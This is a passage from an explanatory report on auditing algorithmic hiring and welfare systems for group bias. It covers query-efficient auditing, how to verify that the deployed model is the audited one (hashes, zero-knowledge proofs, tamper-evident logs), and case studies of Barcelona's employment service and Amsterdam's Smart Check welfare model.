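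Suppose that a screener advances applicants it recognises as Native American 10 points less often than others, but recognises only half of them. The test would measure a gap of 5 points. Detecting half the gap takes about four times as many applications, so an auditor who planned for 10 points could easily find nothing significant. (A model might also respond to a name without being able to identify the group when asked, so a recognition check is only a rough guide.)

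Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that five models favoured women in a Japanese corporate setting, and that deleting the candidate's name removed nearly all of the effect. An auditor who tested those models with anonymous résumés would have found almost no bias. An employer that deletes names before screening would get the same reduction, but other details can still reveal a person's group. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college, even when the résumé gave no name.

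The choice of candidates also matters, because if a screener rejects both members of every pair, the measured gap is zero no matter how biased its scores are. In the test that demanded the top 10%, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so the researchers replaced it.

A perfect paired test would still miss much of what disparate impact law covers, because it varies only the signal of group membership, such as a name. A screener that marks down gaps in employment would give Emily and Greg the same score for the same résumé. But if such gaps are more common among the real female applicants than the male ones, it would still reject women at a higher rate, and an auditor can detect that only with data on real applicants.

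### Getting more from each query

Queries cost money, and a provider may limit how many an outsider can submit. An auditor can use fewer queries by using earlier answers to choose the next one.

In the example of 100 men and 100 women, the impact ratio was 0.94 at a cut-off of 40, 0.80 at 60 and 0.50 at 80. Suppose the auditor knows their scores but not the employer's cut-off. Two test applications show that the tool rejects a score of 40 and advances a score of 80, so the cut-off is between those scores and the ratio is between 0.50 and 0.94. Submitting a score of 20 would add no information, because the tool would reject it under every cut-off that is still possible. Submitting 60 halves the range of possible cut-offs. If the tool advances it, the ratio is at least 0.80.

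Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, apply this idea to language models, which have no simple cut-off to find. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), works as follows:

1. The auditor queries the system on a small stratified sample, which deliberately includes cases from each group.
2. The auditor trains two small stand-in models. Both must match the system's answers so far to within a set tolerance, but one makes the disparity between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
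3. The two results give a range for the true disparity, and the auditor takes the midpoint as the estimate. If the range is narrow enough, the audit ends.
4. Otherwise, the auditor queries the cases on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and returns to step 2.

The researchers tried BAFA on a detector of hateful comments and on GPT-4.1 mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies. They measured how often each system ranked a correct case above an incorrect one, and compared this rate between groups. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall to a given level.

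| Task | Error in the measured disparity | Stratified sampling alone | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hateful comments | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| Occupations | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| Occupations | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The largest saving, about 41-fold, came from a detector in which the researchers had planted a large disparity of about 0.14. On the occupation task, which is closer to a real audit, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter level. The looser level would be little use there, because the permitted error is larger than the true disparity, which was only 0.02 to 0.045.

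BAFA also did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 or so queries on GPT-4.1 mini, probably because the small stand-ins differed so much from it. For the same reason, the range may not contain the true disparity. The auditor needs considerable computing power and must already know each person's group and the correct answer for each case. Employers rarely have that answer for applicants they reject.

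### Records of real decisions

Decision records show what happened to actual applicants, and simple totals can be enough to reveal a disparity. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm used to detect fraud in childcare allowance claims. The Institute had only tables of past decisions and could neither query the system nor see the data behind its predictions. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

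Individual records let an auditor examine each job separately, but a provider can hand over too few records or incomplete ones. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, whose predictions differed by 7 percentage points between Black and White people. More than 10% of the simulated audits identified the wrong group as disadvantaged when they used 1,000 records, and 25% did when they used 500. If the auditor has to rerun the model on the records, one important missing variable can also produce a misleading result.

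An auditor with records and black-box access can look for individual decisions that group membership may have changed. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) scores each applicant twice, once with the real record and once with the protected characteristics and their known proxies set to the values of the most favoured group. The auditor flags the decision if only the second score crosses the cut-off. In a test on census data, the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score included 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group.

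Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes under this same substitution. The method also misses any proxy the auditor has not listed. It could still help an employer with a low impact ratio decide which rejections to reconsider first.

### Inside the model

Access to a model's internal calculations can help explain why its outputs differ. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured members of historically Black colleges' alumni networks, but queries alone could not show whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the colleges. The models' written reasoning did not help either. It never mentioned race or gender in the cases the researchers checked, including 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

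In models whose internals they could access, the researchers averaged the internal activity for text about Black people and for text about White people. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's calculations that corresponds to race. The researchers then shifted the model's internal representation of each résumé along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the colleges. In the other tests, the same edit usually reduced gaps to less than 1 percentage point.

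No auditor could do this through a query page. But an auditor cannot learn from the model's internals who applied for a job, what cut-off the employer chose or whether recruiters followed the recommendations.

### Documents and staff

Documents and staff interviews can show what the developers knew and which alternatives they considered. This matters in a disparate treatment case, which depends on intent, and when a plaintiff argues that the employer could have used a less harmful model. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned the choice much earlier.

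However, documents cannot establish how the finished system behaves. Cen and Alur explain that developers can train many models on the same data, and that these models may differ in accuracy and fairness. A description of the training procedure or the model's structure has the same weakness. Of the kinds of access Cen and Alur compare, only access to the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will use.

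Sometimes an auditor can use documents to build a copy of the system. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net could not query the family allowance fund's fraud-detection model, but it knew enough about the design to reconstruct the model and test it on invented profiles. Zaccour and colleagues simulated this approach for their reoffending model, using real records to train the copy. They needed about 2.6 times as much data to get close to the results of an auditor who could see the original's predictions.

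### How much access should auditors get?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to submit queries. Queries can reveal failures but cannot prove there are none, because no one can try every possible input, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try. Queries also cannot show whether a behavior comes from the model or from any filters around it, and they give little guidance on how to fix a problem. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the model's internals, documentation, code and data when a system needs close scrutiny, and they want every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

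Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and would decide what further access to provide based on the claim the auditor is testing. They doubt that a New York bias audit needs more than black-box access, as long as the auditor knows what the applicants are like, because the law concerns only selection rates.

The two positions are compatible for most bias audits. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples involve rare but dangerous failures of general-purpose models, which random testing would probably miss. A selection rate, by contrast, is an average, which an auditor can estimate well from enough suitable cases. For an ordinary résumé screener, the employer's decision records and settings would usually be more useful than the model's internals. The internals matter when the auditor needs to explain a disparity or judge a proposed repair.

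Providers have reasons to refuse auditors this access. The training procedure may be their most valuable trade secret, and California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments. Decision records contain personal data. A leaked model could help competitors or people who want to misuse it. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

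Even queries carry some risk, because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes an audit that learns only how outputs compare between members of different groups. In the paper's experiments, the audit estimated disparities accurately even though the answers were consistent with several different models. The approach is still experimental, but it shows that an auditor can measure bias without reconstructing the model.

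Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors more access while protecting the provider's secrets. Auditors could work in a secure room on the provider's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They could also run their analyses remotely, through software that returns results without letting them copy the model, perhaps after developing the tests on a mock version. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, common in financial auditing, would give auditors a reason to keep secrets. Casper and colleagues add that the provider's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

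These arrangements cost money, and a small provider may struggle to set them up. Tables of results by group are much cheaper to share, and a provider can protect the people in them by adding a little random noise to each count. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, results based on 1,000 people remained reliable with noise that typically changed each count by about two people. Trade secrets and privacy are poor reasons to withhold such tables, although the noise does not fix the usual problems of small samples.

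## How can anyone confirm that the audited model is the one in use?

A bias audit certifies a tool's outputs only on the **audit set**, the cases on which the auditor observed them. Later applicants' results depend on whichever version is running when they apply. An auditor who had full access to a résumé screener in March may therefore not know whether the software rejecting applicants in October is the same version.

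The audited model and the one in use often differ for innocent reasons, such as retraining, a new cut-off or revised instructions to a language model. A dishonest company could also show auditors a fairer version than the one it uses on applicants. An outsider usually cannot tell these cases apart, and an honest company has no easy way to show that it changed nothing.

An easy first step would be to include cryptographic hashes of the model file and the settings in the audit report. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and even a slight change to the file gives a completely different string, so anyone with the deployed files could check for a match in seconds. But outsiders rarely have those files. If the screener runs on the provider's servers, the person checking has to trust the provider to hand over the right file, and a provider that rents a language model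 from another company may not have the model file at all. A mismatch also shows only that something changed, and the change may have nothing to do with bias.

### When an update changes the gap

It is hard to predict how a routine update will affect a disparity. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites a clinical study in which updating could narrow the gaps between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged. To measure the effect, an auditor can keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it and the updated model on the same new cases with known correct answers. Ceross and Zhu use this method to compare gaps in error rates.

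The comparison can mislead even when everyone is honest, because chance inflates small gaps. Suppose the old version finds 50% of the qualified applicants in each of two groups, and the new version finds 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the update widened the gap by 5 points. The auditor tests both versions on 2,000 qualified people from the first group and 500 from the second. The old version's two rates will rarely match exactly in these samples. Because the auditor records only the size of the gap, not its direction, these chance differences don't cancel out, and the old version's measured gap averages about 2 points instead of 0. The measured increase therefore averages only 3 points. Averaging ten such audits would make the figure look more precise, but it would still be about 3 points on average.

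The result also depends on the statistical method. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits and asked whether updating had reduced the gap by more than half a percentage point, increased it by more than that, or done neither. One standard method of calculating the margin of error gave a definite answer in 81 audits, and three of those answers were wrong. Another, applied to the same data, gave a definite answer in 419 audits, of which 43 were wrong, including 13 that showed a reduction that had not happened. The researchers selected the update histories for this test, so the error rates may not be typical. But a provider that picks the method after seeing the data could pick the one that shows an improvement, so the auditor should choose the method in advance. The auditor should also report each group's rates, since a gap can shrink because the tool got worse for the group it used to serve better.

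In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates to a model would leave the audited gap between groups unchanged. They derive the number of labelled cases an auditor needs, which depends on how varied the permitted updates are. In principle, a provider could promise to make only such updates between audits, but someone would still have to check that it did.

### What an audit set can guarantee

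*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines when an audit's result still holds after a change of model. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of the type it declared, such as a linear formula, as long as the new model gives the same answers on the audit set. If the answers differed, the auditor could detect the switch by asking the same questions again. For example, the audit is **manipulation-proof** to within 5 points if every model the company could switch to has a demographic parity gap within 5 points of the auditor's estimate.

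Whether an auditor can do this depends on how much the tool's answers about the audited applicants reveal about everyone else. Suppose the auditor knows that a tool only compares a known whole-number score with a cut-off. If the tool rejects a score of 59 and advances a score of 60, the auditor can work out the result for every applicant from those two answers. But if a model is flexible enough to treat each applicant as a separate case, its answer about one person reveals nothing about anyone else.

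*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for models that can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the audit set gives a better guarantee than random sampling. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can save a lot of work when the model stays fixed, but it does not help when such a model can be changed. The paper also reports tests of four common types of model on three datasets, with a tenth of the records audited each time. More flexible models left room for a wider range of gaps between groups. Simple linear models left very little room on the two larger datasets but much more on the smallest, which had 395 records.

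Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room remains for a given number of audited records:

largest possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) ÷ s_max

- **N** is the number of people whose results would have to change to make the gap as wide as possible. They are the members of the favoured group whom the tool rejects and the members of the other group whom it selects.
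- **B** is the number of records the auditor can check.
- **s_max** is the size of the larger group.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, so the gap is zero. A version that favoured men as much as possible would select all the men and none of the women. This would change the results of 500 rejected men and 500 selected women, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 records, the formula gives (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = 0.80. The certificate alone therefore does not rule out a later gap of 80 points, even if the auditor chose the 200 most useful records.

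That choice requires knowing which group the company would favour. If an auditor checks a representative 100 men and 100 women, the selection rates for men and women could still differ by 90 percentage points. The new version would still have to select 50 of the audited men and 50 of the audited women, but could select all 900 other men and reject all 900 other women. To limit the possible gap to 10 points, the auditor would have to check 1,800 of the 2,000 records.

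These figures assume a model that can give any answer about anyone and a company that wants the widest possible gap, which describes few employers. A screener that selected 95% of men and 5% of women would be nearly useless for finding good workers, and the gap would soon show in the employer's hiring figures. When Verma and colleagues tested real types of model, the gaps were well below the theoretical bound. With a simple statistical model of reoffending, checking more than about 50 records left very little room for such a gap. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how companies are likely to behave, but it does show that a certificate for a flexible model guarantees almost nothing about the cases the auditor did not check, unless something else commits the company to using that model.

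### Sampling real decisions afterwards

The auditor could learn much more from 200 records by waiting. Suppose that after six months of use, the auditor draws 100 men and 100 women at random from the people the tool assessed and looks up their results. If about half of each group passed, the standard error of the gap in pass rates is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.07. The sample estimates the actual gap to within about 14 percentage points, at the 95% confidence level.

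This estimate does not depend on how flexible the model is or what the company intended, because the company made the decisions before anyone knew which ones the auditor would draw. A margin of 14 points is wide, but drawing 1,000 people from each group would reduce it to about 4. But the method finds a disparity only after the tool has affected people, and it relies on the company's records being complete and genuine.

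### Questions the provider cannot anticipate

An employer choosing a screening tool needs test results before it rejects anyone, so tests in advance remain necessary. They are more trustworthy if the provider cannot prepare for them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who have some private knowledge of the correct answers. If a provider adjusts its answers to look fair, some of them may conflict with what the auditor knows. This protection holds only under certain conditions, and a public benchmark does not provide it because the provider can consult the same data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine published schemes for cryptographic audits and finds that six are at least partly vulnerable if the provider knows the audit data beforehand. It recommends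 fresh data that are independent of the model and its training. Fresh data cost money for every audit, and in hiring the correct answers for rejected applicants are usually missing.

Another approach is to hide the audit set inside a larger one. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose the following procedure:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
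2. The provider runs its model on all of them and locks in the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor looks up the answers for a secret random sample. A technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor read entries in the provider's table without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and also compares some answers with ones obtained elsewhere, for example through the provider's public service.

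Because a dishonest provider doesn't know which answers count, it would have to alter many more of them, and the comparison in step 4 would then be more likely to expose it. The table shows the calculated chance of detecting a provider that hides half of its true gap from an auditor with 50 comparison cases.

| Data | True gap | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
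| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method works best when the gap is large and the groups are similar in size, and it hardly helps in the last row. Lookups are fast, taking about 1 millisecond for a 128-kilobyte table and 3.6 seconds for an 8-gigabyte one, but the provider has to run its model on many more cases than the auditor will use.

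The auditor and the provider both know the candidate set, so the provider could still adjust its answers to every case in it. If the cases are unrepresentative, a good result is also weak evidence of how the system treats real applicants. Only the comparison cases connect the audited answers to the live system. Few employers offer a public service that returns screening results, so the auditor of a résumé screener might have to get the live system's answers to those cases by submitting them as ordinary applications.

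### Proving fairness without showing the model

Cryptography can tie a company to one model while keeping the model secret. The company first publishes a **commitment**, a string that reveals nothing about the model but matches only that version. It can then provide a **zero-knowledge proof**, which lets an auditor verify that a statement about the committed model is true without learning anything else. The statement might be that the model's gap on a certain dataset is below 5 points, or that this model produced a particular applicant's result.

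Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, extend this idea to real decisions, in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The provider commits to a model and proves that its gap on a test dataset is below a public limit.
2. **Use.** The applicant's software signs the application and the provider signs the result, so each has evidence of what the other sent. The applicant's software also sends the auditor a hash of the two, which reveals neither.
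3. **Audit.** The provider proves that the gap across the actual applications is below the limit. Random checks then test whether the committed model produced the recorded results and whether the records match the hashes.

The last phase checks whether the audited model is the one in use. A provider that used a different model for more than a small share of applicants would probably fail the random checks. The applicants don't have to take part in the audit, and the auditor never sees their data. The table compares OATH's running times with those of FairProof, an earlier method that proves a different kind of fairness, namely that the model treats similar people similarly.

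| Method and model | Time to answer an applicant | Later proof, per decision |
|---|---|---|
| OATH, logistic regression | 0.23 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| OATH, neural network with 130 parameters | 0.23 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| OATH, neural network with 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| FairProof, neural network with 130 parameters | 236 seconds | 80 seconds |

OATH assumes that the provider, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, and that applicants give true information. Each application must also state the applicant's group, which many applicants decline to do. The published version sets a separate cut-off for each group, which Title VII forbids in hiring, so an American employer would need a version with a single cut-off. In the EU, a proof of this kind might ease a problem with Article 4a of the AI Act, because an employer barred from sharing records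 of ethnic origin could still prove its selection rates to an outside auditor.

Bank supervision could be an early use. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes how American examiners now rely on documents from banks, a process that can take months and exposes the models and customers' data. The researchers proved the demographic parity gap of a model on 32,768 real mortgage applications, in 32 batches that took less than 4 seconds each. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. The prototype does not yet handle gradient-boosted trees, a popular type of model for tabular data. It also chose its sample with a published code, but a real audit would need a code that the bank could not know in advance.

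In the same project, the calculation at first treated a placeholder code in the mortgage data as a real number, which distorted the measured gap. The researchers found the problem and published a rule for cleaning the data. A cryptographic proof guarantees that the arithmetic on the committed data is correct, but incorrect data will still produce an incorrect gap, even when the proof is valid.

Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet practical for large language models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs of its models' outputs. For the largest models, the extra time and computing the proofs require are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. A provider could plausibly use them if it scores applicants with a small statistical model, but not if it built its screener on a leading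 chatbot.

Uddin and colleagues discuss a faster alternative called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that runs an agreed program and signs a statement of what it ran. The program runs at nearly normal speed, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection on some chips. A trusted execution environment still looks like the more realistic option today for a screener built on a large model.

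### Decision logs that reveal tampering

Much of OATH's protection comes from its second phase, and a company could keep reliable records without zero-knowledge proofs. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the application, the model version, the cut-off, the result and a hash of the previous entry. Changing or deleting an old entry would break the chain of hashes. A company could rebuild the chain from that point on, but its latest hash would no longer match the one an auditor had saved. Hashing takes very little computation, even for millions of decisions.

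An auditor can draw a random sample of real decisions from such a log and be more confident that nobody has rewritten them. If the company has kept the stated version of the model, the auditor can also rerun some of the logged applications through it and check whether the results match.

No one can tell from the log alone whether the company entered every decision, or whether each entry was correct when it was made. If the company gave applicants signed receipts, an applicant whose decision was missing from the log could prove the omission. The log also contains a lot of personal information, so the company has to protect it and eventually delete it.

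### Several auditors working together

All these methods rely on an honest auditor, yet the audited company often chooses and pays the auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading the work across many organisations, such as hospitals, employers and civil society groups. Each one queries the model with its own cases and shares only four numbers with the others: how many cases it has from each of two groups, and how many in each group got the favourable result. The auditors add up these counts before calculating the gap between the two groups. Averaging the gaps found by each auditor would be unreliable because their cases can differ greatly.

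A dishonest auditor could report false counts, so the method, called AUDITOPUS, works in rounds and compares each auditor's new figures with that auditor's earlier ones. If the new figures are S standard errors away from what the earlier ones predict, they get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)². A difference of one standard error reduces the weight to a quarter, and three reduces it to a sixteenth. An honest auditor with unusual cases keeps most of its influence, because its figures are unusual in the same way every time.

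The researchers tested this with 20 honest auditors, up to 19 dishonest ones, and a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The average error in the measured gap was 3.4 percentage points with the weighting and 15.8 without it. The model passed as fair if its measured gap was at most 5 points. When the true gap was 27 or 15 points, it never passed, even with 19 dishonest auditors. When the true gap was 6 points, it wrongly passed in 9% of the runs with dishonest auditors.

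The method assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the provider answers audit queries the same way it answers everyone else's. It therefore protects against a corrupt auditor but does not by itself detect a provider that treats auditors differently. It also needs a lot of data. In these tests, the honest auditors together submitted between about 95,000 and 134,000 biographies, far more than the number of applicants most employers have.

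### What the law requires

No EU or US rule on bias audits appears to require any of these methods. The AI Act's provisions on risk management and monitoring after release, which Ceross and Zhu cite, call for continuing evaluation of high-risk systems but let the provider choose the technique. Neither the Act's record-keeping rules nor California's require logs that reveal tampering, and New York City does not require audit summaries to identify the software version.

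Without waiting for better cryptography, lawmakers could require companies to include hashes of the model and its settings in audit reports and to let an auditor sample real decisions from a tamper-evident log. Hashes and logs are cheap and work with any kind of model, although a provider that rents its model would need the model's developer to supply the hash. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, European authorities could probably obtain much of this information through their inspection powers. A rejected applicant in the US would usually have to sue to get it.

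## Why can a system that passes its audit still treat groups unequally in use?

Men and women can fare differently even when the audit was honest and correct and a matching hash proves that the employer still runs the audited model, because the model is only one part of the process that decides who gets the job. Employers add filters, staff accept or ignore recommendations, and next year's applicants may differ from last year's. Investigations of a job service in Barcelona and a welfare model in Amsterdam show how much such factors can matter.

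### What happens around the model

In this invented example, a résumé screener recommends half of the men and half of the women it evaluates, so its impact ratio in the audit is 1.00. But the employer's application form discards anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, which removes 20 men and 40 women before the screener assesses them. Recruiters then drop 4 of the recommended men and 6 of the recommended women, and bring back 6 rejected men and 2 rejected women.

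| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio since application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Passed the employer's filter | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Recommended by the screener | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Interviewed | 42 | 26 | 0.62 |

The screener adds nothing to the disparity, and an audit of the screener alone would leave out the 60 people it never assessed. Recruiters could also have narrowed the gap by bringing back more women. Any bias in the model reaches applicants unchanged if recruiters follow every recommendation, while recruiters who freely override recommendations introduce any bias of their own.

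A change in who applies can have the same effect. Suppose a screener advances 60% of applicants who have a forklift licence and 20% of those who don't, whatever their sex. At the audit, half of the men and half of the women had a licence, so 40% of each group advanced. The employer then advertises more widely to women, and a quarter of the women who now apply have a licence. The screener now advances 30% of women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.75 without any change to the software.

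Past decisions can also distort the data used to train the next model. Suppose 10% of welfare applications from each of two districts contain errors. The welfare office investigates 300 of 1,000 applications from the north and 100 of 1,000 from the south, and finds errors in 30 from the north and 10 from the south. If the developers retrain the model on these records and treat every uninvestigated application as correct, the north will appear to have three times as many errors as the south. The new model will flag more people there, and the next set of records will seem to confirm the difference. A Dutch commission on profiling in welfare checks recommended using random samples alongside other selection methods to break such feedback loops (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023).

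### Barcelona's employment service

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
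3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people on the shortlist and makes the decision.

Men and women came out level overall. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates depended heavily on the type of job:

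| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The gap in mid-salary jobs is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio of 0.786 is so close to the 0.8 threshold that falling just below it means little. Women's profiles also went to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and the gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors.

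Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the disparity in full-time jobs, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people with. This seems too strong, since a candidate's profile may reflect the kind of work they want. The records also leave out candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women.

According to the paper, an ordinary audit of the model would have found the level result for hiring. This overstates the contrast, because an auditor could have compared shortlisting rates, which were far apart in the early years. The hiring figures are also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist.

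The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if the impact ratio had stayed the same. But if men were ahead in both years and the groups were similar in size, the ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so lower rates explain only part of the improvement. The records show no retraining or deliberate correction that would explain the rest. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to shortlisting would probably have reported adverse impact in 2017 but not in 2022.

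Nobody can say which part of the process caused the disparities. TalentClue did not show the agency or the audit team how it matches and ranks candidates, or any fairness tests of its own. The agency did not record the keywords analysts used, their reasons for rejecting people, or which candidates the search left out. TalentClue also lets analysts filter by sex and age, and no record shows whether they did.

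The data on candidates is also incomplete. Sex is missing from 24.0% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but do not appear in the data at all, either because the service failed to reach them or because someone removed them.

The result for non-binary candidates is the most striking and among the least certain. Analysts shortlisted them in 3.51% of cases (10 of 285 entries), compared with 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. The sample is small and one person can account for several entries, so the evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests. None of the 285 entries reached an employer, but even among Spanish candidates only about 0.5% did, and at that rate one or two would be expected.

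Some of the paper's figures by origin are inconsistent. It lists 242 non-EU candidates and reports that 0.077% of non-EU candidates reached employers, but one person out of 242 would be 0.41%.

Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas.ai, a company that audits algorithms, and used the company's own method. An EU research project funded the work. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, which would create business for companies like Eticas.ai. Despite this commercial interest, the yearly shortlisting figures are a good argument for monitoring.

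### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than most deployers do. The city built it to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications need investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and their account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

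The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use sex, nationality or age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to staff for further checks, which could include a home visit or requests for bank statements.

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

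The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not warranted it. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap almost disappeared in tests. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

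| Who decided | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that the model was barely better than caseworkers at picking the right applications. The city disagreed in its own summary on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists did not have individual records, so they designed tests for the city to run. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

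It may be fair to call the evidence of bias in the pilot "inconclusive." In an invented example, the model wrongly flags 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, however, the same 22% difference would have been statistically significant in groups of 800.

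The cause is also unclear. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer wrongly flagged applicants, but the low one does not explain why the bias reversed. The new bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers' own. Staff also judged which flagged applications deserved investigation, so their views may have influenced the measurement, though nobody has shown that they did.

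In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found bias in their decisions.

The early test was worthwhile because it exposed a large disparity before the model affected anyone. But the reweighted model's good results on past applications did not carry over to new ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighting widened the disparity for full-time parents, a group the city had not examined, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

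The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry is marked "out of use" but does not mention that the pilot failed to confirm this claim. A deployer could avoid some of these problems by treating the first months of use as part of the test, with enough cases to detect a gap between groups and a stopping rule set in advance.

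### Checking every decision without raising false alarms

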